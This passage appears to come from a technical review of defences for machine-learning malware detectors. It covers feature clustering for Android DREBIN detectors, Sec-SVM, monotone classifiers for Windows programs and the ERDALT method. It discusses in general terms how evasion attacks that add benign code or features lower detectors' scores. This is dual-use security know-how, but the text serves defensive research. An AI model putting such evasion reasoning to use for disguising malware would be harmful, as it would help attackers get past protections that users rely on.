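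These attacks now also target neural networks that take the graph itself as input. *IoT-based Android Malware Detection Using Graph Neural Network With Adversarial Defense* (2025) describes an attack that generates altered API call graphs and significantly reduces detection under several assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. *PhantomCall* (2026) modifies the call graphs of Windows programs. SRL, one of the earlier attacks it uses for comparison, produces altered graphs but no working executables, so SRL's success rate is for feature-space attacks.

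### Defences

Chen and colleagues discussed two defences but did not test either. One is the filter for genuine Android names. They doubted that it could be complete, because some legitimate Google packages are part of the app's own files, where an attacker can edit them. Judging by the second experiment, a perfect filter would give the random forest a detection rate of roughly 41% against an attacker willing to add thousands of calls. The other defence is an ensemble of classifiers trained on different features or apps. An attacker would have to fool most of them at once, but could try this by aiming for a more confident "benign" verdict.

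The 2025 study of graph neural networks retrains its detector on the altered graphs, and *MASKDROID* (2024) trains a detector on call graphs with parts hidden. Both change how the classifier learns but keep the call graph as its input.

Berger and colleagues instead changed the representation in MaMaDroid 2.0, which combines the transition probabilities with other static-analysis features. They report that it caught more than 90% of the malware under each attack they tried, while the original detector caught less than 30%. Some of these attacks targeted call-graph detectors and others targeted detectors that use static features. An attack on one kind of feature leaves the other largely intact, which gave the combined detector an advantage in these tests. An adaptive attacker would change both, and the same additive approach had already defeated each kind separately in the Android HIV experiments.

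## Android features built from clusters of dependent features

MaMaDroid groups calls by name, so an attacker who knows the names also knows which feature an added call will change. Another option is to group features that tend to appear in the same apps. Bostani, Zhao and Moonsamy (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Android Malware Detection*, did this with DREBIN's features and counted a group only when enough of its features were present. Their detector caught 87% of attacked malware when the attacker could only query it, up to ten times per app, but 13.8% when the attacker knew the detector and its groups. Grouping also lowered the detection rate for unaltered malware from 87.2% to 77.5%.

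### Why group dependent features

An app that sends text messages normally contains both a call to the text-sending function and a request for permission to send texts. This is a feature dependency, meaning that the value of one feature limits or predicts the value of another. DREBIN treats the call and the permission as separate binary features, and its linear classifier gives each its own weight. An attacker can therefore add a feature with a negative weight without adding the features that usually accompany it.

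Some of those weights come from spurious correlations, where a feature is associated with a label in the training data but has nothing to do with what makes an app malicious. For example, if many of the malicious training apps come from Chinese app markets, a detector may learn to treat signs of those markets as evidence of malware. Spurious signs of benign apps are more useful to an attacker. If a certain web address is common in benign training apps, an attacker can add it to malware to lower the score without changing the malicious code.

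Bostani and colleagues expected groups of dependent features to reflect what an app does. They reasoned that malware modified to evade detection still does what the original did, so the two should look more alike when represented by these groups.

### From correlations to clusters

The method distinguishes primary features, which limit the values that other features can take, from secondary features, which don't. This distinction comes from research on detecting network intrusions. The method infers the limits from correlations in the training apps.

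The clustering technique comes from Bostani, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Level Up with RealAEs*, and Bostani (2025) describes it in detail in his doctoral thesis, *Rethinking the Security of Machine Learning in Malware Detection*. For binary features, the thesis uses the phi coefficient. Suppose a apps have both features, b have only the first, c have only the second and d have neither. Their correlation is

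r = (a·d − b·c) ÷ √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

If 85 of 1,000 apps have both the text-sending call and the permission, 15 have only the permission, 5 have only the call and 895 have neither, r is about 0.89. A value of 1 would mean the two features always occur together.

The clusters then form as follows:

1. Calculate the correlation between every pair of features. The 2024 detector used DREBIN's 10,000 most frequent features, which form almost 50 million pairs.
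2. Find the sets of features with correlations above 0.9 and choose one feature from each set at random as a primary feature.
3. Link every other feature to a primary feature through a chain of correlations. The strength of a chain is its weakest correlation, and each feature joins the primary feature that it can reach by the strongest chain.
4. Use the strength of that chain as the feature's weight in the cluster.

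The clusters form an optimum-path forest. Each cluster is a tree with a primary feature at its root, and every feature belongs to exactly one cluster.

A chain can put two features in the same cluster even if they seldom occur together. Suppose feature C has a correlation of 0.2 with primary feature A and 0.6 with feature B, which has a correlation of 0.7 with A. The chain from C through B to A has a strength of 0.6. If C's correlation with another primary feature, D, is 0.5 and no chain to D is stronger, C joins A's cluster with a weight of 0.6, even though its direct correlation with D is higher than with A.

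### One new feature per cluster

The detector replaces each cluster with a single binary feature. For cluster i, with weights w_j and original feature values x_j, the new feature is

l_i = 1 if σ(Σ w_j x_j) > θ, and 0 otherwise

where θ is a threshold and σ(s) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s)) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Since the weights are positive, the sum is never below 0 and σ is never below 0.5. The threshold therefore has to lie between 0.5 and 1.

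Take a cluster of three features with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and a threshold of 0.7:

| Features present | Weighted sum | σ | New feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| First | 0.4 | 0.599 | 0 |
| First and second | 0.7 | 0.668 | 0 |
| All three | 0.9 | 0.711 | 1 |

The classifier treats an app with only the first two features the same as an app with none of the three. An attacker has to add all three to switch on the new feature.

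### What the sigmoid contributes

Bostani and colleagues expected the sigmoid's curve to soften an attack, because the function flattens out for large inputs and its output then changes only gradually. However, the classifier never receives the value of σ. It receives only the 0 or 1 that results from comparing σ with θ. Because σ always rises with the sum, the condition σ(s) > θ is equivalent to

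s > ln(θ ÷ (1 − θ))

With θ = 0.7, the right-hand side is about 0.847. Comparing the plain sum with 0.847 would produce the same features for every app, as would using any other strictly increasing function with a matching threshold. The sigmoid only changes the scale on which the designer sets the threshold.

The output also changes in a single step. In the example, the third addition changes the new feature from 0 to 1, and the detector's score changes by that feature's full weight. Any protection comes from the threshold, because additions that don't reach it leave the new feature at 0. Once the new feature is 1, further additions to the cluster change nothing, as with any binary feature.

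Adding original features can only switch new features on. But the classifier can give a cluster a negative weight, so the detector is not monotone. An attacker who completes enough benign clusters can therefore lower malware's score below the detection threshold. With unlimited additions, the lowest possible score is still f_min, with the sum now taken over clusters.

The threshold may also make evasion by removal easier. If malware has all three features in the example and the classifier treats the cluster as a sign of malware, hiding the feature with a weight of 0.2 turns off the whole cluster. The 2024 tests covered only added features, but DroidBreaker has since shown that attackers can hide calls from static analysis.

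### The cost on unaltered apps

Bostani and colleagues drew their data from the collection of about 170,000 Android apps that Pierazzi and colleagues had used. They trained on 45,000 benign and 5,000 malicious apps and tested on 25,000 benign and 5,000 malicious ones. An app counted as malicious if at least four antivirus engines flagged it and as benign if none did. They compared four linear detectors:

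| Detector | Malware caught | Benign apps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original DREBIN features | 87.2% | 1.4% |
| Sec-SVM | 77.0% | 1.0% |
| 500 selected DREBIN features | 79.5% | 1.3% |
| Cluster features | 77.5% | 1.3% |

The cluster detector missed about 1,125 of the 5,000 malicious apps, while the original missed about 640. Overall accuracy fell only from 96.7% to 95.1%, but that drop understates the loss because five sixths of the test apps were benign.

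One likely reason for the lower detection rate is that the threshold discards weak evidence. With θ = 0.7, a group of features weighted 0.1 each does not affect the score until nine of them are present. The original detector could use each feature separately, including a rare string that happened to identify one malware family.

### Sec-SVM, the comparison defence

Demontis and colleagues introduced Sec-SVM in 2017. It uses the same features and the same type of linear classifier as DREBIN, but sets a lower and an upper limit on every weight:

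w_min ≤ w_s ≤ w_max

The limits spread the weight more evenly and cap k, the most that one change can lower the score. Clustering is instead meant to limit ε, the number of classifier inputs that an attacker can change.

Even weights help most against an attacker who can change only a few features. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) found that, under some circumstances, a detector's robustness to such attacks was clearly related to how evenly its decisions depended on its features. But the limits on weights also apply to features that indicate malware, so a single suspicious call can no longer raise the score much. This may explain why Sec-SVM detected about as little unaltered malware as the cluster detector.

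### Tests with transferred attacks

The tests used PK-Greedy, the white-box attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, and EvadeDroid, a black-box attack by Bostani and Moonsamy. Both insert code from benign apps into malware. Bostani and colleagues allowed EvadeDroid ten queries per app and let it increase an app's size by up to half.

In the first experiment, both attacks targeted the original DREBIN detector, and the other detectors then classified the altered apps. These are the robustness rates:

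| Detector | PK-Greedy, transferred | EvadeDroid, transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Sec-SVM | 97.6% | 72.1% |
| 500 selected features | 30.7% | 49.8% |
| Cluster features | 97.9% | 94.6% |

Neither attack accounted for the clusters. In a separate test, PK-Greedy evaded the original detector by adding only 9.2 features on average. A few features chosen for their individual weights will rarely complete a cluster, and they have little effect on Sec-SVM because its weights are evenly spread. EvadeDroid added 66.5 features on average, which may be why its samples evaded Sec-SVM more often.

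The test was also easier because it included only malware that all four detectors had caught before the attack. This left out apps that the cluster detector would have missed even without an attack.

Bostani and colleagues also plotted training malware and attacked apps in two dimensions, using the 100 most important features of each representation. As they had predicted, the two groups were closer together with cluster features than with the original ones. But the attacked apps came from PK-Greedy's attack on the original detector, so the plot doesn't show whether apps designed to evade a detector that uses cluster features would also resemble ordinary malware.

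### Tests with direct attacks

In the second experiment, each attack targeted the detector under test. Producing working apps takes a long time, so the researchers used only 500 malicious apps. They also adapted PK-Greedy to the clusters by giving it information about which clusters mattered most to the classifier and which original features belonged to each.

| Detector | Robustness rate, PK-Greedy | Robustness rate, EvadeDroid | Features added by PK-Greedy | Features added by EvadeDroid |
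|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DREBIN features | 0.0% | 26.8% | 9.2 | 66.5 |
| Sec-SVM | 6.6% | 31.9% | 37.9 | 77.5 |
| 500 selected features | 0.6% | 45.9% | 19.6 | 62.1 |
| Cluster features | 13.8% | 87.0% | 86.1 | 56.7 |

The cluster detector did best against both attacks, but more than six out of seven PK-Greedy apps still evaded it. Sec-SVM's robustness rate against PK-Greedy was 97.6% with transferred samples and 6.6% with direct ones, so the transferred test alone would have made it look almost impossible to evade. The "up to 55%" improvement over Sec-SVM in the 2024 paper's abstract is the difference of 55 percentage points against EvadeDroid. The difference against PK-Greedy was about seven points.

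PK-Greedy had to add 86 features on average to evade the cluster detector, more than twice as many as for Sec-SVM. This increases the attacker's work, although each addition takes little effort because the code is inserted automatically. Allowing more additions hardly raised PK-Greedy's success rate. The remaining apps may be hard to disguise, or the attack may have lacked suitable benign code to insert. A better attack might disguise some of these apps too, so 13.8% is an upper limit on the detector's robustness to an attacker with full knowledge.

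Whether the clusters are worth using depends on how much malware attackers disguise and how much they know. If the attacked apps are typical of the malware each detector catches, then under attack by EvadeDroid the cluster detector would catch about 67% of all malware and the original about 23%. Because the original does better on unaltered malware, the cluster detector would catch more overall only if attackers had disguised more than about 18% of the malware with EvadeDroid. With PK-Greedy, that share rises to about 48%.

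### Few evasions, or a search that failed to find them

The 87% robustness rate against EvadeDroid could mean that few working apps evade the cluster detector, or that EvadeDroid failed to find the ones that do. PK-Greedy's results favour the second explanation, because PK-Greedy also inserts benign code and it found evasive versions of most of the malware it attacked.

Because of the threshold, a black-box search gets little feedback from adding features one at a time. EvadeDroid keeps an added piece of code only if it improves the chance of evasion. In the three-feature example, adding the first feature and then the second doesn't change the detector's output. An attack that discards additions without a visible benefit will therefore never add all three, even if the cluster has a negative weight and adding all three would lower the score.

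The number of insertions fits this explanation. EvadeDroid inserted an average of 1.00 pieces of code against the cluster detector and 2.54 against Sec-SVM. If these averages cover only successful evasions, as the counts of added features do, almost every success against the clusters needed only one piece of code. Bostani and colleagues take the low number to mean that most of the available code was not good enough to evade their detector. It could also mean that the attack couldn't detect partial progress. A similar problem arises when a flat gradient makes a neural network look robust.

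Hiding progress is still useful in practice because it slows down an attacker who has few queries and doesn't know the clusters. But ten queries is a small budget, and the study doesn't report results for a larger one. The 500-feature detector also suggests that part of the gain had nothing to do with dependencies. Shortening the feature list raised the robustness rate against EvadeDroid from 26.8% to 45.9%, about a third of the improvement from the clusters, but gave almost no protection against PK-Greedy.

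Testing with both kinds of attack was sensible. In their later study of adversarial training, Bostani and colleagues warn against assuming that an attack with perfect knowledge is always the hardest to withstand. Researchers have since built additive attacks on DREBIN features other than the two used here.

### Does correlation show how an app works?

A strong correlation between two features doesn't establish that one needs the other. A call that sends a text fails without the matching permission, but an app can request the permission and never use it. Correlation is symmetric, so it can't show which feature depends on the other. Features may also occur together only because many developers copy the same library.

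In his thesis, Bostani partly checked how well the learned dependencies describe working apps. He attacked a neural network that used DREBIN's features and examined the features each attack added. A feature passed the check if every feature perfectly correlated with it was also present, along with at least one other feature from its cluster. On average, 73.8% of the features added by PK-Greedy passed, compared with 44.6% for PGD, which ignores the dependencies.

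The learned dependencies therefore contain real information about Android apps. But about a quarter of the features PK-Greedy added broke the rules, even though its apps are built to work, so the rules describe what is usual in an app rather than what it needs to work. Bostani acknowledges that rules learned from a limited sample exclude some apps that could exist.

Another experiment in the thesis suggests that the choice of clusters matters. It used the dependencies to make attacked training samples more realistic, then tested the retrained linear detectors with transferred PK-Greedy samples. The robustness rate was 82.9% with the optimum-path forest. A simpler method, which chose from a fixed number of each feature's strongest correlates, reached at most 69.4%. Using the weakest correlates gave 11.6% to 24.0%.

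That experiment changed the training data but not the feature list, so it can't show why the 2024 detector was more robust. A direct test would compare the learned clusters with random groups of features of the same sizes, under the same threshold. If the random groups did as well, the protection would come from requiring several features at once rather than from the dependencies between them.

The cluster with the most negative weight in the 2024 detector raises a similar doubt. It contains three screens from a component called `xmlparser`, three web addresses with Alibaba or Taobao in their names, and a permission related to displaying content in other apps. Bostani and colleagues consider this cluster relevant to an app's function, whereas they regard the feature with the most negative weight in the original detector, a Google Play web address, as a possible spurious correlation. But the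 cluster could equally be the trace of one company's code that many benign apps happen to include. The detector would then rely on a spurious correlation with a group of features instead of with a single feature. An attacker would need to add more strings to exploit it, but none of them would have to affect the malware's behaviour.

### The INTERNET-permission test

Bostani and colleagues tested one suspected spurious correlation. Most benign training apps requested Android's INTERNET permission and most malicious ones did not, so the original detector had learned to treat the permission as a sign of a benign app. Adding the permission to the malicious test apps that lacked it reduced the original detector's detection rate on these apps from 96.4% to 86.3% but had no effect on the cluster detector.

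This confirms that one common permission could mislead the original detector. The evidence that clustering solves the general problem is weaker, because the test changed only one feature and the threshold is designed to suppress such changes. If the permission has a small weight in its cluster, adding it alone will usually leave the new feature at 0, whatever the classifier has learned about the cluster. A harder test would add enough features to complete each suspicious cluster and measure how many malicious apps then passed as benign.

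The affected apps were also unusual. Before the change, the original detector caught 96.4% of them, compared with 87.2% of all malicious test apps.

### The choice of threshold

Bostani and colleagues recommend a moderate value of θ. If it is too low, a few added features can switch on a cluster, and if it is too high, the detector loses information it needs to recognise malware. They did not measure how θ affects detection or robustness, and left this to future work.

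Small changes in θ could have a large effect. In the thesis, a primary feature has a weight of 1. If the 2024 detector used the same weights, a primary feature would switch on its cluster by itself at θ = 0.7, because σ(1) = 0.731. Any other feature with a weight above 0.847 would do the same, including those that correlate with a primary feature at more than 0.9. Clustering would then not protect the strongest features.

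| θ | Weighted sum required | Smallest number of features that could be enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | More than 0.405 | 1 |
| 0.70 | More than 0.847 | 1 |
| 0.75 | More than 1.099 | 2 |
| 0.90 | More than 2.197 | 3 |

If no weight is greater than 1, as the table assumes, any θ above 0.731 would force an attacker to add at least two features from a cluster that the app doesn't yet have. It would also hide any cluster from which an unaltered malicious app has only one feature, which would probably lower the detection rate further. A single threshold for all clusters may suit some better than others, since a small cluster with weak correlations may never reach it.

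### Clusters that go out of date

The clusters describe which features occurred together in the training apps, and those patterns change as developers adopt new libraries and Android adds new functions. If a library update removes the feature with a weight of 0.2 in the earlier example, apps that use the new version have a sum of 0.7 instead of 0.9. The cluster feature then falls to 0, even though the apps behave as before. A detector that used the features separately would lose only one of three pieces of evidence.

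Bostani and colleagues recommend rebuilding the clusters periodically before retraining the classifier. Each rebuild involves recalculating the correlations, choosing new primary features and converting all the training apps to use them. They describe the extra computation as small compared with extracting features from the apps. A rebuild could change the detector in unexpected ways, because the method chooses primary features at random and a feature may move from one cluster to another.

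The 2024 tests can't show how often rebuilding would be needed. The researchers chose training and test apps at random from the same collection, so the detector was never tested on apps much newer than its training apps. Training on older apps and testing on newer ones, as Onwuzurike and colleagues did with MaMaDroid, would measure how quickly the clusters become less useful.

### Later uses of the dependencies

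Bostani's thesis, published in September 2025, repeats the 2024 results for the cluster detector and still lists the choice of threshold and tests on other detectors as future work. It also uses the dependencies in adversarial training, where they constrain the attack instead of changing the features that the detector sees. Whenever the attack adds a feature, it must also add every feature perfectly correlated with it and at least one other from the same cluster.

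This approach barely worsened detection on unaltered apps. A neural network using DREBIN's features caught 81.0% of malware both with and without it. Against PK-Greedy limited to 30 added features, the network trained this way had a robustness rate of 92.7%, about nine points higher than after adversarial training without the dependencies. The advantage was larger with a shorter list of 337 API calls and smaller with a detector that used counts.

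The 92.7% is not comparable with the cluster detector's 13.8%, because the classifiers were different and 30 additions is far below the average of 86 that PK-Greedy needed to evade the clusters. Still, the results suggest that a designer can benefit from feature dependencies without losing ten points of detection. Combining the two approaches might help further, because the later study by Bostani and colleagues found that adversarial training often works better on short, dense feature lists. But that study used the ordinary DREBIN and RAMDA features, and the cluster detector had no adversarial training.

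## Windows features that an attacker can only increase

The cluster detector gave some groups of features negative weights, so an attacker could still lower a file's score by completing enough of those groups. A monotone detector's score never falls when a feature value rises, so an attacker who can only increase features cannot lower it. However, a 2018 monotone detector for Windows programs caught only 62% of new malware, compared with 75% for an ordinary one. The protection also depends on which features the detector uses. In 2025 tests on EMBER's features, many of which an attacker can lower, a monotone neural network had a robustness rate of 71.5%, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network.

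### Why additions can't lower the score

For two feature lists, x ≤ x′ means that no value in x is greater than the corresponding value in x′. A detector f is monotone if

x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′)

A linear detector is monotone when none of its weights is negative. In the invented Android example, an attacker lowered the detector's score from 1.90 to 0.85 by adding three benign features. Without those features' negative weights, the score would have stayed at 1.90.

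But those weights also prevented false alarms. A legitimate messaging app might have the permission to send texts, the call that sends them and all three benign features. It would score 0.40 with the original weights and pass, but without the negative weights it would score 1.45, above the threshold of 1.00. The designer could raise the threshold to let such apps through, but the detector would then miss more malware.

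### Sorting features by how attackers can change them

A monotone classifier gives no protection if the attacker can lower the features. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) therefore examined 13 categories of binary features from an earlier Windows detector. They kept features that were hard to change, or easy to change in only one direction, which left all or part of eight categories. They dropped features that an attacker could easily set to either value, such as the network addresses a program contacts, which change if the attacker moves to another server.

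Some features became one-way only after Incer and colleagues redefined them:

- A program can load a library function when it starts or while it runs, and an attacker can easily switch between the two. One feature now covers both.
- Packers are tools that hide a program's contents. An attacker can replace one packer with another, so a single feature records whether the program uses any packer at all.
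- Counts of file operations became a series of binary features for "at least 1", "at least 2", "at least 4" and so on. A program that opens 40 files has a 1 for "at least 32" and a 0 for "at least 64". Opening more files can only switch on further features.
- An attacker can remove a trusted company's digital signature but can't easily obtain one. The signature features are therefore reversed, with 1 meaning that the signature is absent.

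These choices rest on judgements about what is difficult for an attacker, and some may be wrong. In 2019, Microsoft described several malware families whose makers had signed their programs with trusted certificates, often after impersonating a legitimate company. Incer and colleagues counted a signer as trusted only if it had signed at least 100 benign programs in their data and no malicious ones, and they checked the list by hand. A certificate would therefore help an attacker only if it were in the name of a listed company, in which case it would change a feature from 1 to 0 and break the guarantee.

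Dropping every feature that an attacker can set freely may also discard useful evidence. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) instead describes limiting how much such "low-cost" features can affect the score. If they can lower it by at most 0.40, a file that scores more than 0.40 above the threshold will stay above it however the attacker changes those features.

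### The loss in detection

Incer and colleagues used data on 1.1 million programs that the scanning service VirusTotal examined between 2011 and 2014. Removing unsafe features cut the number of features from about 200,000 to about 100,000. For each of five dates, they trained the detectors on scans made before that date and tested them on the next 40,000 scans.

| Detector | Features | Malware caught | Benign programs flagged |
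|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | All | 74.6% | 0.9% |
| Monotone | Reduced list | 61.9% | 1.0% |

Incer and colleagues call the difference of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. It ranged from 8 points in July 2013 to 20 in June 2014. The monotone detector had both fewer features and a restricted classifier, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the loss comes from each. An ordinary classifier trained on the reduced feature list would show this.

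The study did not include any attacks. Its guarantee is deduced from the analysis of the features and applies only to malware that the detector catches before any modification. The detector misses the other 38%.

Monotonicity also doesn't stop a detector from going out of date. Incer and colleagues trained the monotone and ordinary detectors on scans from before late July 2013 and tested them on programs from June 2014. The monotone detector caught 45% of the malware and the ordinary one 48%. Both also flagged at least four times as many benign programs as they had at first.

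Other researchers proposed monotone detectors around the same time. Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, trained neural networks without negative weights and then tried relaxing the restriction to recover accuracy. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the idea to logs of what a program does as it runs. Each new line in the log can only raise the score, so a detector can stop a program as soon as its score crosses the threshold, because later activity cannot reverse the verdict.

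### Running a monotone detector beside an ordinary one

Incer and colleagues combined their two detectors to recover some of the lost detection, flagging a program if either one did. Each detector had to use a stricter threshold because the combination produces the false alarms of both. At a false positive rate of about 1%, the combined detector caught 73% of the malware. The monotone part alone caught 56%, so an attacker limited to the permitted changes could lower the detection rate by at most 17 percentage points.

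Microsoft adopted the same approach in its Defender antivirus in late 2018. Its first monotone models were logistic regressions, which pass a weighted sum of the features through an S-shaped function. Microsoft reported that they caught less malware overall than its ordinary models but stopped some that the others missed. One of them blocked malware that no other model blocked, on an average of 200,000 devices a month.

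Microsoft combines its models in a stacked ensemble, in which another classifier learns how much weight to give each model's output. Such an ensemble doesn't automatically keep the monotone model's guarantee, because benign content that lowers an ordinary model's score may also lower the combined score.

### Ordering programs by what an attacker can do

In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) put the argument in a more general form. Let M be the set of transformations available to an attacker, such as adding a section to a program. They write

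P ≤_M P′

if the attacker can turn program P into program P′ by applying transformations from M any number of times, including zero. Many pairs of programs have no order, because the attacker can't turn either into the other. Two different programs can also each be ≤ the other, if the attacker can make a change and then undo it.

A detector with feature mapping φ, score f and threshold τ is robust if, for every pair with P ≤_M P′,

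f(φ(P)) ≥ τ implies f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ

In other words, the attacker cannot modify a detected program so that the detector classifies it as benign. The definition allows changes that turn a benign verdict into a malicious one, because malware authors have no use for them.

Other problems need a stricter definition. *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2020) studies classifiers that identify who wrote a piece of code. An attacker may want to hide the real author or frame someone else, so the paper's definition requires the classifier's answer to stay the same after every permitted change. The two definitions agree when the attacker can reverse every change, because P and P′ must then receive the same verdict.

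Robustness can lower accuracy even for the best possible detector. Suppose an attacker can give a malicious program exactly the same features as a benign one. A robust detector then has to flag both the benign program and the original malware, or neither.

### The proof

Gimenez and colleagues prove that a detector is robust if both of its parts are monotone. The feature mapping is monotone if no transformation in M lowers any feature. The proof has three steps:

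1. If P ≤_M P′, then φ(P) ≤ φ(P′), because the feature mapping is monotone.
2. It follows that f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′)), because the classifier is monotone.
3. If the detector flags P, then f(φ(P)) ≥ τ. The score of P′ is at least as high, so the detector flags P′ too.

The attacker may make any number of changes of any size. To apply the proof, a designer only has to check that no single transformation lowers a feature, because then no sequence of transformations can lower one.

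A detector with an unrestricted classifier could also be robust if attackers couldn't change its features at all. The conserved features of PDFs are similar, because an attacker can't alter them without breaking the malware. Gimenez and colleagues reject this approach for Windows programs because attackers can change almost any static feature to some extent, for example by adding useless content.

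Detectors differ in how well they resist an attacker who can also remove or move content. On PDFs, Chen and colleagues could prove robustness to insertions for a larger share of malware with their monotone detectors than with neural networks they had trained to resist both insertions and deletions. But the networks resisted unrestricted attacks better.

### Forty features, and why byte histograms don't qualify

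Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features by hand, assuming that the attacker doesn't have the malware's source code. Someone who rents malware from its developer, for example, may not have it. The features include the number of sections, the number of imported functions and the total entropy of a section. Others record signs of tampering, such as a missing signature or a change to the DOS stub, a small program that tells users of the old DOS system that the file won't run there.

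The guarantee holds only if the attacker cannot decrease these features. An attacker with the source code could remove imports, and one without it may be able to hide them with a packer.

EMBER's byte histogram doesn't meet the condition. It divides the number of times each byte value occurs by the total number of bytes, as Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2020) explain in *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware*. Added content can therefore lower these shares, just as it can lower MaMaDroid's probabilities. For example, adding 1,000 nonzero bytes to a 1,000-byte file that contains 200 zeros lowers the share of zeros from 0.20 to 0.10.

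Reversing some of the features, as Incer and colleagues did with signatures, would not help. The shares add up to 1, so whenever one rises, another must fall. An attacker can raise or lower any of them by choosing what to add. Raw counts would avoid the problem, because adding bytes can't lower them. In an Android detector, Herzog and colleagues avoid a similar problem with averages by keeping only the maximum.

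The word "total" in "total entropy" may matter for the same reason. If it means the average entropy per byte multiplied by the number of bytes, adding bytes can never lower it, though it can lower the average. For example, a section in which each of the 256 byte values occurs once has an entropy of 8 bits per byte, or 2,048 bits in total. Adding 256 zeros lowers the entropy per byte to about 5.0 bits but raises the total to about 2,550.

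### Is every robust detector monotone?

Gimenez and colleagues also argue for the converse, that one can rewrite any robust detector as a monotone classifier on suitably processed features. They look for a function g that turns the original features into new ones and a function h that turns them back, such that

f(φ(P)) = f(h(g(φ(P))))

and the combination of h and f is monotone.

The proof ranks all feature lists by the detector's score and assumes that no transformation can lower a program's rank if the detector is robust. But the definition of robustness only requires a detected program's score to stay above the threshold. If the threshold is 0.50 and adding a section lowers a program's score from 0.90 to 0.70, the program's rank falls, but the program is still detected, so the detector can still be robust.

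The argument works if it uses the detector's verdicts instead of its scores. The new feature is 1 if the detector flags the program and 0 if it doesn't. If the detector is robust, no transformation can change this feature from 1 to 0, so the feature is monotone, and so is a classifier that outputs it unchanged.

This also shows how weak the result is, since the only feature it guarantees is the detector's own answer. The original proof allows the same shortcut with scores, because g can be the detector's score. Even a fragile detector can satisfy the equation this way, since a score is always a monotone function of itself. In a robust detector, attackers must also be unable to push the new feature below the threshold, which the equation doesn't ensure.

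The converse therefore doesn't help a designer find good features, because constructing g this way requires already having a robust detector. It does mean that a search restricted to monotone classifiers can in principle produce any robust set of verdicts, provided that it allows every possible g. ERDALT, the method Gimenez and colleagues propose, allows only linear g.

### How ERDALT learns its features

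ERDALT stands for "Empirically Robust by Design with Adversarial Linear Transformation". It learns from examples of attacks which combinations of features an attacker can't lower. For a program P and a transformation T, the perturbation vector is the change in the features:

δ = φ(T(P)) − φ(P)

Gimenez and colleagues give the example of an attacker who replaces calls to a function called CreateFile with calls to an equivalent, CreateFileEx. Each replacement lowers one count by 1 and raises the other by 1, so the first count isn't monotone. Their sum is:

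| Version of the program | CreateFile | CreateFileEx | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Two calls replaced | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| One further call added | 2 | 2 | 4 |

For the same reason, Incer and colleagues manually merged the two ways of importing a function. ERDALT is designed to learn such combinations with a linear layer L, which computes weighted sums of the original features. If a sum gives CreateFile a weight of a and CreateFileEx a weight of b, replacing CreateFile with CreateFileEx changes the sum by b − a. Training pushes this change to be at least zero, which requires b ≥ a. If the attacker can also make the opposite replacement, the two weights must be equal.

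The layers above L form a monotone neural network. Training minimises the sum of three terms: the detection error, a penalty when L gives a negative output for a known perturbation vector, and a term that encourages each new feature to depend mainly on one original feature.

Suppose an attacker applies n transformations with perturbation vectors δ₁ to δ_n. Because L is linear,

L(φ(P′)) − L(φ(P)) = L(δ₁) + … + L(δ_n) ≥ 0

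None of the new features can decrease, so the monotone network can't give the altered program a lower score. This proves that ERDALT is robust if the set of possible perturbation vectors is finite, the designer knows all of them, and L gives no negative output for any of them.

### When the assumptions fail

To simplify the learning, Gimenez and colleagues assume that a transformation changes the features by the same amount in every program. That holds for the CreateFile example but not for byte shares. If an attacker adds text in which 10% of the bytes are the letter "e", the share of that letter falls in a program where it was 20% and rises in one where it was 5%.

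Combining the shares doesn't solve this problem. If a weighted sum of byte shares gives some bytes a higher weight than others, an attacker can lower it by adding only the byte with the lowest weight, unless the file already consists entirely of such bytes. Only a sum that gives all bytes the same weight is safe from every addition, and that sum is the same for every file because the shares add up to 1. A useful combination would have to include something that rises with each addition, such as the file's size.

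ERDALT also had just 1,033 attacked samples to learn from, while EMBER has more than 2,300 features, so the perturbation vectors can't cover every direction in which an attacker might move the feature list. Training penalises negative outputs but doesn't rule them out, so small ones may remain if they improve detection. Gimenez and colleagues describe ERDALT as empirically robust, whereas they consider a monotone classifier on their 40 features certifiably robust.

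### Tests of the two feature lists

Gimenez and colleagues trained their detectors on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 benign programs. The test data contained 4,611 benign programs and 55,000 malicious ones from 550 malware families, none of which were in the training data. They then ran eight black-box attacks on 200 malicious programs that the detector had caught, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack. The robustness rate is the share of these programs that none of the attacks could disguise.

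| Classifier | AUC, 40 features | Robustness rate, 40 features | AUC, EMBER | Robustness rate, EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone neural network | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.7% | 93.5% | 88.6% | 0% |

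The choice of features mattered much more than the choice of classifier. With the 40 features, even the nearest-neighbour classifier withstood the attacks on 93.5% of the programs, compared with none when it used EMBER's features.

Monotonicity helps only if the attacker can't lower the features. With EMBER's features, the monotone classifiers were less robust than the ordinary ones. A likely reason is that an attacker who can lower some of these features never raises a monotone detector's score by doing so, but might raise an ordinary detector's score.

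With the 40 features, the monotone classifiers detected malware poorly. The monotone network's AUC was about 21 points below the ordinary network's, though neither missed an attacked program. One possible reason is that large legitimate programs often have many sections and imports, and a monotone classifier, unlike an ordinary one, can't learn that high values sometimes suggest a benign program. The detector by Incer and colleagues had far more specific evidence, with about 100,000 features, many of them for particular files or libraries.

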